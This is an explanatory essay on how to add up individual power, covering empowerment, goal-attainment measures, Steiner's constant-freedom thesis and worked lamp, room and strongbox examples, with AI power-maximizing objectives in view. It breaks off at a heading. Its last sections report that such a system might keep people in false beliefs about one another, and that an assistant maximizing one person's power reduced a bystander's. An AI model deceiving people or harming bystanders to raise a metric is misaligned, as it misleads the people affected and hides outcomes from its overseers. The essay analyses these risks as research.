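# Adding up individual power when people can constrain one another

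## What is being added, and how the sum goes wrong

Power, in one common sense, is the range of outcomes a person can bring about. Someone who can choose among ten jobs has more power than someone who can take only one, whichever jobs they end up in. An aggregate of human power is a single figure for how much power a group has. The obvious way to calculate it is to measure each member's power and add up the results, but this works only if the members don't affect one another. When they do, the sum goes wrong because much of what people can do is limit what others can do. A landlord can lock a tenant out, and a government with a veto can block what every other government on a council wants.

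Several kinds of people still want such a total. Political theorists want to compare how free whole societies are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), philosophers began only in the last three decades to ask whether it makes literal sense to call one society freer than another. Designers of voting bodies want to know how much influence a given distribution of votes gives each member, and how much the members have in total. And some researchers have proposed human power as the objective of an AI system. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives such an objective from a list of axioms, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) contains a similar aggregate across people and time. An error in the sum would do the most damage in this last case,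 because the system would act on the number.

### Measuring one person's power

The most direct method is to count options. A driver who can turn left, turn right or go straight on has three, and a roadblock on one of the streets leaves two. But it is hard to decide what counts as one option. If I can leave the house in a red shirt or a blue one, it is not obvious that these are two options, or that the choice of shirt should count as much as the choice between leaving and staying. Theorists also disagree about whether to count single actions or combinations of them. A law against some action usually leaves people physically able to do it, so the number of single actions open to them may not change at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ian Carter solves this by counting combinations, because nobody can do the forbidden thing and also do whatever the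 punishment would prevent.

Empowerment is a measure from information theory, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and the likely reason is that owning it keeps an option open. The definition treats a person's actions as messages. Imagine an observer who sees only the later state of the world and tries to work out from it what the person did. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the person's actions could carry to that observer:

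E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action (or sequence of actions), S′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the actions, so the measure describes what a person could do rather than what they will do. The original version measures influence through the person's own later perception, so a value of zero means the person has no influence they can perceive.

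*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that when each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different resulting states. Uncertainty about the results lowers it. A button that lights a lamp every time gives its owner 1 bit of empowerment, while one that works half the time, on a lamp that otherwise stays dark, gives about 0.32 bits.

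The third method starts from a list of goals a person might have. The person's goal-attainment capability for each goal is the probability that they would reach it if they pursued it, perhaps with a discount for delay. Adding up these capabilities, in one way or another, gives the person's power. Heitzig and Potham use this method and represent a goal as a set of states of the world, so that measuring power doesn't require assuming which goal the person actually has. A person who can choose between k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power, and the other two methods give the same result in this simple case.

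In other cases the methods can give very different results. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three time steps and four possible goals, and a robot assistant can set up the controls in two ways. In the first setup, the person can operate a board of seven on-off toggles, but every route to a goal is blocked. The person can produce 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, which makes 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the toggles are frozen and the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty. Only 13 histories are then possible, so empowerment falls to about 3.7 bits, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first setup.

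That example is deliberately extreme. In 1,000 random environments where every outcome was also a possible goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and goal-attainment power ranked states in broadly similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean the same order). Even with that level of agreement, two totals could still easily lead to different conclusions.

Using goals to measure power has a drawback: the result depends on which goals are listed and on a model of how people behave when they pursue them. Heitzig and Potham regard the dependence on a model of behaviour as an advantage, because the model can allow for mistakes. Someone facing an enormous menu may choose badly, so that extra items eventually reduce what the person can reliably get, whereas empowerment keeps rising with every distinct item. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure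 is by itself a safe objective for an AI system.

### Why the unit is the bit

A bit is one yes-or-no choice between two reliable outcomes, and a choice among k such outcomes is log₂ k bits. We take logarithms because the numbers of outcomes multiply when people make separate choices. Suppose ten people each have a lamp with its own switch. Each person can bring about two outcomes, and adding these counts gives 20. But together they can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns of light, so the sum of the counts is almost useless as a measure of what the group can do. In bits, each person has 1, the sum is 10, and log₂ 1,024 is also 10. Any other base would work as well, with a different unit, but base 2 makes the simplest choice equal to 1.

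The sum of individual powers in bits is therefore exactly right for people who do not affect one another. This case gives a standard for judging the sum when they do.

Using logarithms also involves a judgement about whose options matter. A person who goes from one option to two gains 1 bit, and so does a person who goes from 1,000 options to 2,000. Anyone who adds up bits is treating these gains as equal, perhaps without noticing. A person with only one option, who cannot change what happens, adds zero to the total.

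### Two switches and one lamp

*Individual power* is the range of outcomes one person can bring about, given an assumption about everyone else. *Joint power* is the range of outcomes a group can bring about when its members choose together. The ten people above have a joint power of 10 bits.

*Power over others* is the part of a person's power that consists in deciding what other people can do or what happens to them. A slave-owner has it even if he never interferes with the slave. It can also arise without anyone aiming at it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a simulation of two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. A controller ran each pendulum's motor to maximise that pendulum's own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, and the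 tendon held the weaker one back. The objective did not reward holding the other pendulum back, but the dominant pendulum generally had more empowerment than either did when the two were evenly matched and both stood upright.

A staircase light is the smallest case in which individual and joint power differ. Anna and Ben each have a switch, and the lamp is on when one switch is up and the other is down.

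Suppose first that Anna and Ben each know the other's setting. If Ben's switch is up, Anna gets light by putting hers down and darkness by putting hers up. She can reliably get either outcome, so she has 1 bit of power, and by the same reasoning so does Ben. The sum is 2 bits.

Now suppose that, for each of them, the other's setting is a coin toss. The lamp is on with probability one half whatever Anna does. An observer who sees only the lamp learns nothing about her switch, so her empowerment is zero, and so is Ben's.

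Together, Anna and Ben can set the switches in four ways, but these produce only two outcomes, light and dark. Their joint power is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit in both cases.

| What each assumes about the other's switch | Anna | Ben | Sum | Joint power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Up with probability 0.89 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Coin toss | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

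In the middle row, the sum matches the joint power only because an overstatement and an understatement happen to cancel out at that probability. They don't cancel out at 0.95 or 0.8.

Measuring power by goals does not avoid the problem. Suppose the two goals are "light" and "dark". If Anna knows Ben's setting, she can reach either goal for certain, so her capabilities add up to 2, which gives her 1 bit of power. If a coin toss decides Ben's setting and she doesn't know the result, she reaches each goal with probability one half, so her capabilities add up to 1, which gives her zero bits.

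The literature on empowerment uses both assumptions. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes context-dependent empowerment, which takes the state of the surroundings as known, from general empowerment, which averages over the states they might be in. For Anna, Ben's switch is part of the surroundings. Either version is a valid description of one person's position, but the total ranges from 0 to 2 across the table even though the people and the wiring are the same in every row.

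The discrepancy arises because both switches affect the same outcome. If the positions of the switches mattered in themselves, there would be four possible outcomes. Anna and Ben would each control their own switch whatever the other did, and their individual powers would add up to 2 bits, the same as their joint power. Whether there is a discrepancy can therefore depend on how finely one describes the outcomes.

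### Three errors

The 2-bit total comes from *double counting*, which means crediting the same control over an outcome in full to more than one person. Anna has full control of the lamp only if Ben's switch stays put, and Ben has full control only if Anna's does. They cannot both exercise full control at once, because if Anna wants the lamp on and Ben wants it off, one of them will not get what they want.

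In the coin-toss case, the sum *misses what people can do only together*. Anna and Ben could have light whenever they agreed on it, yet their total is zero. The same omission can occur in much larger systems. Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents, and they treated the other agents' actions as interference when computing each agent's empowerment. Under the standard rule, by which neighbours align their headings, average empowerment fell steadily as the flock came to move in one direction. This is a reasonable description of the individual agents, since each had less control over its own heading, but it leaves out where the flock could go if all its members turned together.

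*Cancellation* happens when one person's gain in power offsets another's loss, so the total doesn't change. For example, Anna and Ben live in separate flats, and each has a lamp and the switch that controls it, so each has 1 bit of power. If the landlord moves Ben's switch into Anna's flat, Anna has 2 bits and Ben has none, but the sum is still 2. Joint power is also 2 bits before and after the move, so comparing the sum with it doesn't reveal the change. It might help to look at what each bit controls. Anna's second bit is control over Ben's lamp, so a total that left out power over others would fall from 2 bits to 1.

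There is some evidence that gains and losses go together in this way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced that of a bystander, someone the assistant affects but does not serve, in 27 to 56 per cent of computer-generated environments. These figures do not show how often a total would have hidden the bystander's loss, which depends on how much the other person gained and how one combines the gain and the loss. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate gives more weight to the least powerful, which makes such losses harder to hide, but they say they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power.

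### The order of decisions

Anyone who wants a better total has to make a series of decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. The first is whether total freedom can vary at all, since on one view whatever freedom one person loses, another gains. If it can vary, the next decision is what to assume everyone else does while measuring one person's power. This choice changed the lamp's total from 2 bits to 0. The next decisions are whether control over other people counts as power, and which options people cannot all use at once. After that, it makes sense to compare the sum with what the group can do together, and to pick a formula for combining individual figures.

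A formula chosen in this way still needs checking. Voting bodies are a good first test because their rules are explicit, so one can work out exactly when a vote makes a difference. Vetoes and other checks and balances are harder cases because one person's power is largely the power to stop someone else. In simulated worlds, one can test what a system does when it tries to increase the aggregate. How far to trust an aggregate of human power depends on how it performs in all of these tests.

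## Deciding whether total freedom can vary at all

When the landlord moved Ben's switch into Anna's flat, the sum of their powers stayed at 2 bits. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that freedom is always constant-sum, meaning that the total within a given group of people never changes and one person can gain only what others lose. If he is right, there is no reason to calculate the total, and only its distribution can get better or worse.

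Steiner developed his view of freedom in *Individual Liberty* (1975), "How Free?" (1983) and *An Essay on Rights* (1994). He writes about freedom rather than power, but the two are close because he is interested in what a person could do without anyone stopping them, whether or not they want to do it. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, states the thesis that total freedom is constant as long as the amount of space and the range of material objects stay the same.

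### How the total comes out constant

The argument starts from a narrow definition of unfreedom, on which a person is unfree to do something only if other people prevent it. A prisoner is unfree to leave the cell, whereas someone who can't jump over a house is merely unable to. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles to motion. Garnett names Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer among its recent defenders. Carter and Kramer are Steiner's two main critics, but all three make a person's degree of freedom depend on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents.

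Steiner then gives a physical account of action, in which doing something means using particular things in particular places at particular times. Cycling to the station at eight o'clock uses a bicycle, a stretch of road and about ten minutes. Simmonds (1995), in *The Analytical Foundations of Justice*, a critical article on Steiner's book, explains that two actions are therefore incompatible if they need the same component, or if one needs something that the other requires for a preliminary step. Steiner accordingly treats freedom as the possession of physical things, including conditional possession. I am free to ride my bicycle even when I'm not using it, because I would have it if I decided to ride.

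A constant total requires two more premises. Control has to be exclusive, so that if Anna has the bicycle at eight o'clock, nobody else has it then. Each item, meaning a thing or a place at a given time, also has to have someone who controls it. This will be true if whoever stops other people from using a thing gets to use it as a result. In a village with 10 people and 100 items, each item then adds 1 to exactly one person's count, so the counts add up to 100 however the villagers divide the items. If a thief takes Ben's bicycle, Ben's count goes down by 1 and the thief's goes up by 1.

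In "How Free?", Steiner proposed a formula for a person's degree of freedom, which Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, gives as

F / (F + U)

where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents the person from performing and U is the number that somebody does prevent. In the village, F + U is 100 for everyone. A villager who controls 12 items has a freedom of 12/100, and the ten fractions add up to 1. They would also add up to 1 if the village had 200 items or 1,000. Market shares behave the same way: they always add up to 100 per cent, whether the market is growing or shrinking.

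This helps to make sense of what Steiner says about technology. We seem able to do things the ancient Athenians couldn't, such as fetching a can of beer from the fridge. According to Simmonds, Steiner replies that the new freedom comes with new unfreedoms, since I can open my own fridge but not yours. The formula shows how the two might balance. If ten people have one fridge each and can open only their own, each scores 1/10 and the total is 1. If one of them buys a second fridge, she scores 2/11 and the other nine score 1/11 each, so the total is still 1.

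Simmonds objects that the Athenians couldn't open our fridges either, so we seem to have all of their limitations and some abilities they lacked. As he understands Steiner, Steiner would answer that nobody *stopped* the Athenians, so they were not unfree. Simmonds thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that freedom is purely a relation between people, which is what they disagree about.

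Simmonds's objection seems decisive for measuring power. A fridge adds to what its owner can bring about, even when the neighbours buy fridges too. A total that can't go up when everybody gets a fridge is a total of shares. Cote also points out that the idea behind the formula (more unprevented actions make you freer, more prevented ones make you less free) doesn't justify this particular formula. One could just as well report F alone, and the total would then rise with the number of things. So the thesis needs Schmidt's condition about a fixed stock unless one uses the ratio.

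### Compossible rights

Steiner also wanted people's rights to be compossible, which means that everyone can exercise all of their rights at the same time, whatever they choose to do. Suppose a band has the right to rehearse in the village hall on Tuesday evenings, and a chess club has the right to play there in silence on the same evenings. These rights are not compossible, but they would be if the chess club had Wednesdays instead. Steiner similarly treats rights as a kind of property in particular things, places and times, so no two rights can conflict if no two people's property overlaps.

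A Cato Institute review of the book explains why one might want this. On the traditional liberal view, rights define what each person may do so that people can avoid conflict, and rights that clash cannot serve that purpose. Interests clash all the time, so a theory that treats every interest as a right will have clashing rights. Simmonds, who is more sceptical, says Steiner assumes that two conflicting duties are a logical contradiction, whereas many philosophers think someone can have two duties and be unable to fulfil both. He also notes that intellectual property is not a right over objects or spaces. A patent, for instance, restricts what other people may do with their own tools and materials, so it is not obvious how to fit patents into a system of separate domains.

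Some sets of rights are compossible and others are not, but the conservation of freedom is supposed to hold under any set of rights, and even when people ignore them. If the band and the chess club both turn up on Tuesday with a right to use the hall, their rights conflict, but on Steiner's view the hall still contributes the same amount to total freedom, because one of them will end up controlling it. The total can also change when rights are compossible. Two neighbours might each have a garden, with a strip of land between them that neither may enter. Their rights never conflict, yet opening the strip to one of them would give that neighbour more room without taking any from the other.

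### Two people in a room

Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, gives a counterexample that uses Steiner's fraction. A room has ten equal units of space, each just big enough for one person. If Anna has the room to herself, she can be in any of the ten units, and her freedom with respect to the room is 10/10. If a wall divides the room in half and Anna and Ben get one side each, each has 5/10. Without the wall, each takes up only one unit at a time and leaves the other nine open to the other person, so each has 9/10.

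Taking down the wall benefits both people on this measure, so one person's gain is not always another's loss. This conclusion doesn't require adding anything up.

The table covers these cases and one more, in which two units are closed to both people. The last column gives the two people's joint power, counting each combination of positions they can occupy as a separate outcome.

| Arrangement | Anna | Ben | Sum | Joint power |
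|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has the room, Ben is outside | 10/10 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 bits |
| A wall divides the room in half | 5/10 | 5/10 | 1.0 | 4.6 bits |
| Each has four units, two are closed | 4/10 | 4/10 | 0.8 | 4.0 bits |
| They share the whole room | 9/10 | 9/10 | 1.8 | 6.5 bits |

The 1.8 involves double counting, because when Anna and Ben share the room, the sum includes the eight empty units once for each of them. But joint power, which counts each combination of positions only once, also rises when the wall comes down, from 25 combinations to 90. So double counting explains only part of the increase in the sum, and Anna and Ben can do more without the wall.

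Carter's example keeps Steiner's ratio and physical account of action, and the divided and shared rooms contain the same amount of space. But Carter denies that control is exclusive. Either person could step into an empty unit, so both possess it in Steiner's conditional sense. Steiner could restore exclusivity by counting only the space that people actually occupy. But then people would be free to do only what they are already doing, and the point of including conditional possession was to avoid that.

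Steiner might object instead that Anna can't rely on the empty units, because Ben may get there first. If we count only what each person can be sure of whatever the other does, Anna and Ben each have only the unit they are standing in, or 0.1. The total still varies, contrary to the thesis, because it is 0.2 for the shared room and 1 for the divided room. The wall therefore raises the total on this way of counting, whereas it lowered the total on the earlier one.

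The benefit of sharing also depends on how crowded the room is. If we extend Carter's calculation to n people, each can be in 11 − n of the ten units, so the total is n(11 − n)/10. This rises to 3 with five or six people and falls back to 1 with ten, when nobody can move. In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), Carter says total freedom can change with scarcity, the form of property rights, and people's tendencies to cooperate and to consume resources. Consumption seems the most straightforward of these. If I burn the last of the firewood tonight, nobody can use it tomorrow, so the stock of usable things is not fixed.

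Carter also offers an explanation for Steiner's long attachment to the thesis. Both believe that people have a right to equal freedom. If the total can vary, we can't use equality alone to choose between a lot of freedom for everyone and very little for everyone, so we have to add that more freedom is better. Steiner wants a theory of justice that makes no claims about what is good for people, and a constant total would let him avoid this one. That may well be why the thesis matters to him, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is true.

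### Losses that nobody gains

Schmidt has a simpler objection. Suppose one person breaks another's legs. The victim can do much less than before, and it is hard to see who can do correspondingly more. Carter's room gives a numerical example. If someone breaks Ben's legs while he and Anna are sharing the room, Ben can only stay where he is, so his freedom falls from 9/10 to 1/10. Anna gains nothing, because Ben still takes up one unit. Her freedom stays at 9/10, and the total falls from 1.8 to 1.0.

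Schmidt presents this as a consequence of his view that being free to do something means being able to do it. But the example works with a weaker assumption. Even on Steiner's definition, whoever broke Ben's legs has prevented him from walking. The doubtful premise is that whoever prevents a use gains that use for themselves. A landlord who welds a door shut and throws away his tools has kept the tenants out of the room, but he can't get in either.

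Schmidt's other example, better sanitation for the working class, does depend on his definition. People who recover from cholera can do more than before, but if nobody caused the illness, it never made them unfree on Steiner's definition. Schmidt's total goes up because he is measuring something different. His measure is better for a total of human power, since a sick person can bring about fewer outcomes whatever caused the sickness.

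In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Matthew Kramer likewise takes freedom to require ability, so he can use the sanitation example. He also considers which actions people can combine. According to Schmidt, this is how Kramer finds a loss of freedom in G. A. Cohen's locked room, where any one of ten prisoners can leave, but only one. A total based on combinations can fall even if each person keeps all their individual options.

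Kramer changes the measure further. As Carter describes it, Kramer multiplies the physical extent of the actions available to a person by weights that reflect how valuable those actions are. He restricts the weights to values that freedom in general serves, rather than anything someone might care about. With these weights, the total could vary even in the village, where control is exclusive and someone controls everything. If an hour of Anna's labour counts as 2 when she controls it and as 1 when Ben does, transferring that hour from Ben to Anna raises the total by 1.

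Carter rejects the weights because he thinks they measure the value of particular freedoms, even when the list of values is restricted. People who disagree with him about which measure is more useful still face a difficulty when they compute a total. If the total increases only because the weights favour the new owner, the increase reflects the choice of weights, and whoever chose them should have to defend them separately.

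### Did abolishing slavery increase total freedom?

In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, Matt Zwolinski considers the abolition of slavery, which one would expect to increase the total freedom in a society if anything did. Abolition in the United States freed about 12 per cent of the population, but it also took away slave-owners' freedom to force people to work, restrain them and beat them without the law interfering. Zwolinski thinks it was right to take these freedoms away, but he still counts them as freedoms. To find out whether the total went up, we would have to subtract the owners' losses from the slaves' gains, and he doubts that there is a unit for measuring both.

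On Steiner's premises, abolishing slavery leaves total freedom unchanged. Suppose an owner controls sixteen hours of an enslaved man's day. After abolition, the man controls those hours himself, so he gains exactly what the owner loses. Steiner can still condemn slavery, because he believes in a right to equal freedom, which slavery violates about as badly as anything could. On his view, slavery was wrong because of how it distributed freedom, and abolition redistributed it.

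Others avoid this result by denying that the owners lost any freedom. Liedtke (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Freedom and Justice*, discusses moralised definitions, on which people are free to do only what is morally permissible. Ralf Bader, whom Liedtke quotes, accepts the consequence that stopping people from acting impermissibly does not infringe their liberty. Enslaving people was never permissible, so on this view no loss of freedom offsets the slaves' gain, and total freedom rises.

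This total can't help anyone decide whether slavery is wrong, because we have to decide that before we can calculate it. Carter makes this objection to moralised definitions in general, arguing that if freedom is to be a reason for preferring one set of rights to another, we can't define it in terms of rights. Liedtke thinks both sorts of definition have their uses. That seems fair for political philosophy as a whole, but if we use a total to judge an institution, our definition of freedom can't already assume whether that institution is wrong.

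A better reason to think that total freedom rose is that, as in the case of the broken legs, slave-owners prevented a great deal that they could not then do themselves. An owner who kept a man from learning to read could not write the letters that the man would have written, and an owner who crippled a man for running away did not gain the use of the man's legs. Suppose there are eight ways a man could spend the day. If his owner can make him do any of the eight, abolition transfers 3 bits from the owner to the freed man and the total does not change. If the owner can only choose between sending him to the fields and keeping him in the house, the owner loses 1 bit and the freed man gains 3, so the total rises by 2.

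Abolition may also have reduced total freedom in some ways. The owner of fifty people could order them to dig a canal. After abolition no individual could do this, so the owner's loss may not be matched by a gain in anyone else's individual power, although the fifty could still dig the canal together if they agreed to. The total also depends on whether the owner's control over other people should count. It still seems much more likely than not that abolition increased total freedom, since owners destroyed so many options that they could not use themselves. But this is a judgement about how slavery worked and does not follow from the definition of freedom.

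Zwolinski's demand for a unit still needs an answer. He borrows an example from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who compares London with communist Albania. Albanians, unlike Londoners, could not vote or practise their religion, but Albania had very few traffic lights. Zwolinski imagines that over a year red lights stop people 18,623,545 times, while the denial of the vote stops them 42,658 times. Counting this way would make Albania freer in this respect, which hardly anyone believes.

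Carter measures an action by how much space and time it takes up. Cote explains why Carter doesn't simply count actions. A driver who extends an arm out of the window to signal a turn performs two actions on one theory, and one action under two descriptions on another. Carter takes the second view, which ties each action to a bodily movement, and he gives movements more weight the further their foreseeable effects extend. Someone who can start an avalanche by clapping has more freedom than someone who can't, in proportion to the region the avalanche covers. If a person could fire the same shot with either hand, the bullet's path counts only once.

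It isn't clear that this gives the right result for London and Albania, since marking a ballot takes up much less space than driving across a city. Carter could reply that governments which abolish elections also tend to close borders and lock people up, which prevents a great deal of movement. He claims that his measure's comparisons fit our intuitions better than one might first expect. Kramer's weights deal with the example more directly, because they can make a vote count for more than a green light, but they also bring values into the measure.

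### What a variable total has to assume

Total freedom can't vary if every item has exactly one controller, the stock of items is fixed, and a person's freedom is the number of items they control. Giving up any of these assumptions makes variation possible, but the choices are not equally good. Letting several people count the same empty space fits how people share rooms and roads, but it counts the space more than once, so the sum needs to be checked against joint power. Letting the stock grow makes no difference if the measure is a ratio like Steiner's. Weighting the items can make the total vary in almost any case, so a change in a weighted total is weak evidence that anything has changed apart from who holds what.

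The safest assumption to drop is that power depends only on which things people control. It also depends on what they can do with those things. Breaking someone's legs doesn't change the amount of matter in the world, but it reduces the outcomes that people can reach. How people divide things can also change the total, even if the amount of things stays the same. In Carter's room, the shares add up to 1 whether Anna has all the space or she and Ben have half each, but joint power is 3.3 bits in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Anna can only be in one place at a time, so going from five places to ten gives her 1 extra bit, while Ben loses the 2.3 bits he had from choosing among five.

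The lamps are different because Anna can operate two switches as easily as one. Moving Ben's switch leaves the total unchanged, as Steiner would predict, so cancellation is still possible even with a measure that can vary.

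## Choosing what everyone else is assumed to do

If total power can vary, calculating it requires a figure for each person's power, and that figure depends on what the others do. Suppose Anna and Ben each hold one key to a strongbox with two locks, which opens only if both turn their keys at the same time. Anna can keep the box shut by not turning her key, but she can open it only if Ben turns his too. Measuring her power over the box therefore requires an assumption about what Ben will do.

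The staircase lamp example gave a rough idea of how much this assumption matters. A proper comparison needs an exact measure, and Heitzig and Potham's is useful because it explicitly accounts for other people's behaviour.

### The chance of attaining a goal

Heitzig and Potham write C for a person's goal-attainment capability for a particular goal. They calculate it by looking one step ahead at a time:

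C = 1, if the person has already attained the goal

C = 0, if they haven't and nothing more can happen

C = γ × (the expected value of C one step later), in every other case

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so a goal that takes longer counts for less. If Anna is certain to attain a goal in three steps and γ is 0.9, her C is 0.9³, or 0.73. If she has a 50% chance of attaining it in three steps and no chance after that, her C is 0.36. Other people affect C through the expected value, because the likely next state depends on their actions as well as Anna's.

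The formula rests on six conditions. One is that the current value of C depends only on its possible values one step later and their probabilities. Another is that if two situations lead to the same next state with the same probability, the value of C in that state can't affect which situation is better. Together the conditions make C a kind of average, but they would also allow averaging on a transformed scale, on which an even chance might count for less than half a certainty. Heitzig and Potham use the plain average because it is the simplest option, and they call this a pragmatic choice. They instead deal with reliability when they combine the goals.

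### From chances to bits

A person's individual power is

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

with one term for each possible goal. (This I has nothing to do with the mutual information in the formula for empowerment.) The exponent ζ, or zeta, is a number greater than 1.

Heitzig and Potham again start from conditions that the measure should meet. It should treat all goals alike, and its comparison of two situations shouldn't depend on goals that are equally attainable in both. So the measure is a sum to which each goal contributes separately. Adding a goal that the person can't attain shouldn't change the total, so a C of zero must contribute zero. Discounting every goal by the same factor shouldn't change which of two situations gives a person more power, so each contribution must be C raised to an exponent.

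Heitzig and Potham also require powers over unconnected things to add up, as the powers over the ten separate lamps did. If Anna has a lamp and a radio that don't affect each other, her power over both is her power over the lamp plus her power over the radio. This requirement is the reason for the logarithm.

A preference for reliability makes ζ greater than 1. If a person becomes a little less likely to attain a doubtful goal and more likely, by the same amount, to attain a safer one, their power should go up. For example, Anna might have to choose between two coin tosses, one that gives her tea or coffee and one that gives her juice or milk. She can attain each of the four drinks with probability one half. With ζ = 1, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit, the same as someone who can choose either of two drinks with certainty. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and she has zero bits.

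Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. Someone who faces k equally likely outcomes and can't influence them has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, while someone who can choose any of the k outcomes has log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret the first case as nature having all the power, and they think its figure should be the negative of the second, which is true only if ζ is 2. This is mainly an argument from neatness, and it would be reasonable to try other values too.

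When a coin toss decides Ben's switch on the staircase, Anna's power over the lamp is −1 bit with ζ = 2, compared with the earlier figure of zero, which used ζ = 1. Heitzig and Potham normally prevent negative power by requiring every state, including the present one, to belong to some possible goal, so that at least one C is 1. Anna's power can be negative here because the lamp goals concern only the result of the next move.

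### The strongbox

Suppose the only goals are to have the box open and to have it shut after the keys have had their chance to turn, with ζ = 2 and no discounting. Let q be the probability that Ben turns his key. If Anna wants the box open, she turns hers and succeeds with probability q. If she wants it shut, she leaves her key alone and always succeeds. Her power is therefore

I = log₂ (1 + q²)

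which is 1 bit if Ben always turns his key, 0.32 bits if he does so half the time, and zero if he refuses. Ben's power depends on Anna in the same way. Their joint power is 1 bit throughout, since together they can have the box open or shut.

| Assumption about the other person | Chance that the other turns the key | Each person's power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed as observed, turning the key | 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
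| Fixed as observed, not turning it | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | ½ | 0.32 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Averaged over the goals "open" and "shut" | ½ | 0.32 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Hostile | 0 when one wants the box open | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Responding strategically, both want it open | 1 or 0 | 1 bit or 0 bits | 2 bits or 0 bits |

The choice of ζ matters only when the other person's behaviour is uncertain. If Ben turns his key half the time, Anna's power is 0.58 bits with ζ = 1 and 0.17 bits with ζ = 3, but if he always or never turns it, ζ makes no difference.

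### Random people and people with goals

Heitzig and Potham average over the goals other people might have. For each goal Ben could have, their model of human behaviour gives the probability that he turns his key, and q is the average of these probabilities. If he always turns it when his goal is "open" and never when his goal is "shut", q is one half. Heitzig and Potham adopt this method mainly because an AI system can calculate q without knowing what Ben wants.

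The result in the table is the same as for a Ben who acts at random, but only because there happen to be two goals and two actions. Suppose Ben sits at a panel with ten buttons, and only one of them turns his key. If he presses buttons at random, q falls to one tenth and Anna has 0.014 bits. If he presses the right button whenever he wants the box open, q is still one half and Anna still has 0.32 bits. The random assumption is easy to apply because it needs no theory of what people want, but the answer depends on how finely we divide their actions. It also badly understates power that depends on coordination. If the box has ten keys and ten owners who each turn theirs half the time, the owners' powers add up to less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, although together they can open the box whenever they like.

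Averaging over goals makes the answer depend on the list of goals instead. If Ben's list contains one goal that needs the box open and three that need it shut, q is a quarter and Anna's power drops to 0.09 bits. The answer also depends on when one takes the average. Heitzig and Potham average Ben's behaviour before working out Anna's chances. Calculating Anna's power separately for a Ben who wants the box open and a Ben who wants it shut would give 1 bit and zero, which average to 0.5 bits rather than 0.32.

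A more serious difficulty is that people's goals are often correlated. If Anna and Ben are business partners who always want the same thing, Ben will turn his key whenever Anna wants him to, so she has 1 bit of power. If they are divorcing and always want opposite things, she has none. In both cases, Ben might want the box open half the time over a year. An average over Ben's goals that ignores Anna's gives 0.32 bits either way, so it understates the power of people who cooperate and overstates the power of people in conflict.

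### What people expect of one another

So far Anna has known enough to turn her key when she wants the box open. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 version of the theory, people plan using fixed beliefs about one another, which may be wrong. The AI system therefore uses two estimates of a person's chances of success. The person's own estimate determines how they act. The system then predicts how often they will succeed by acting that way, given its own predictions of what other people will do. Only the predicted success rate counts towards the person's power.

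False beliefs can reduce a person's power on this measure. Suppose Anna is convinced that Ben will never turn his key, although he does so half the time. She thinks her own key makes no difference. Leaving habits aside, the model assumes that people choose at random between actions that seem equally good to them, so she turns her key half the time whatever she wants. She therefore succeeds a quarter of the time when she wants the box open and three quarters of the time when she wants it shut. Her power is log₂ (1/16 + 9/16), or −0.68 bits, exactly 1 bit less than if she understood her situation.

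The 2025 version makes a different assumption about the AI system itself. People plan as if the system will take whichever action is worst for them among those it hasn't promised to avoid. Suppose a robot holds the second key and always turns it, but has never promised to. When Anna wants the box open, she expects the robot to let her down whatever she does, so she turns her key only half the time and has 0.32 bits. If the robot then commits to turning its key, Anna can count on it and has 1 bit, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed. This pessimism is meant to give the system a reason to make commitments and is, in the paper's words, "not for realism".

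Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper drops the worst-case planning and leaves the model of human behaviour open. An example of such a model still includes beliefs about other people, and a system still has a reason to make commitments, because people plan better when they know what it will do. But a measure that depends on beliefs can reward deception. Heitzig and Potham point out that a system might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would make them less likely to attain their goals. If neighbours will look after a shared garden only as long as each believes the others are doing their part, a system that raises aggregate power might have reason to keep them from finding out who isn't. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and what the system predicts.

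### Taking people as they are

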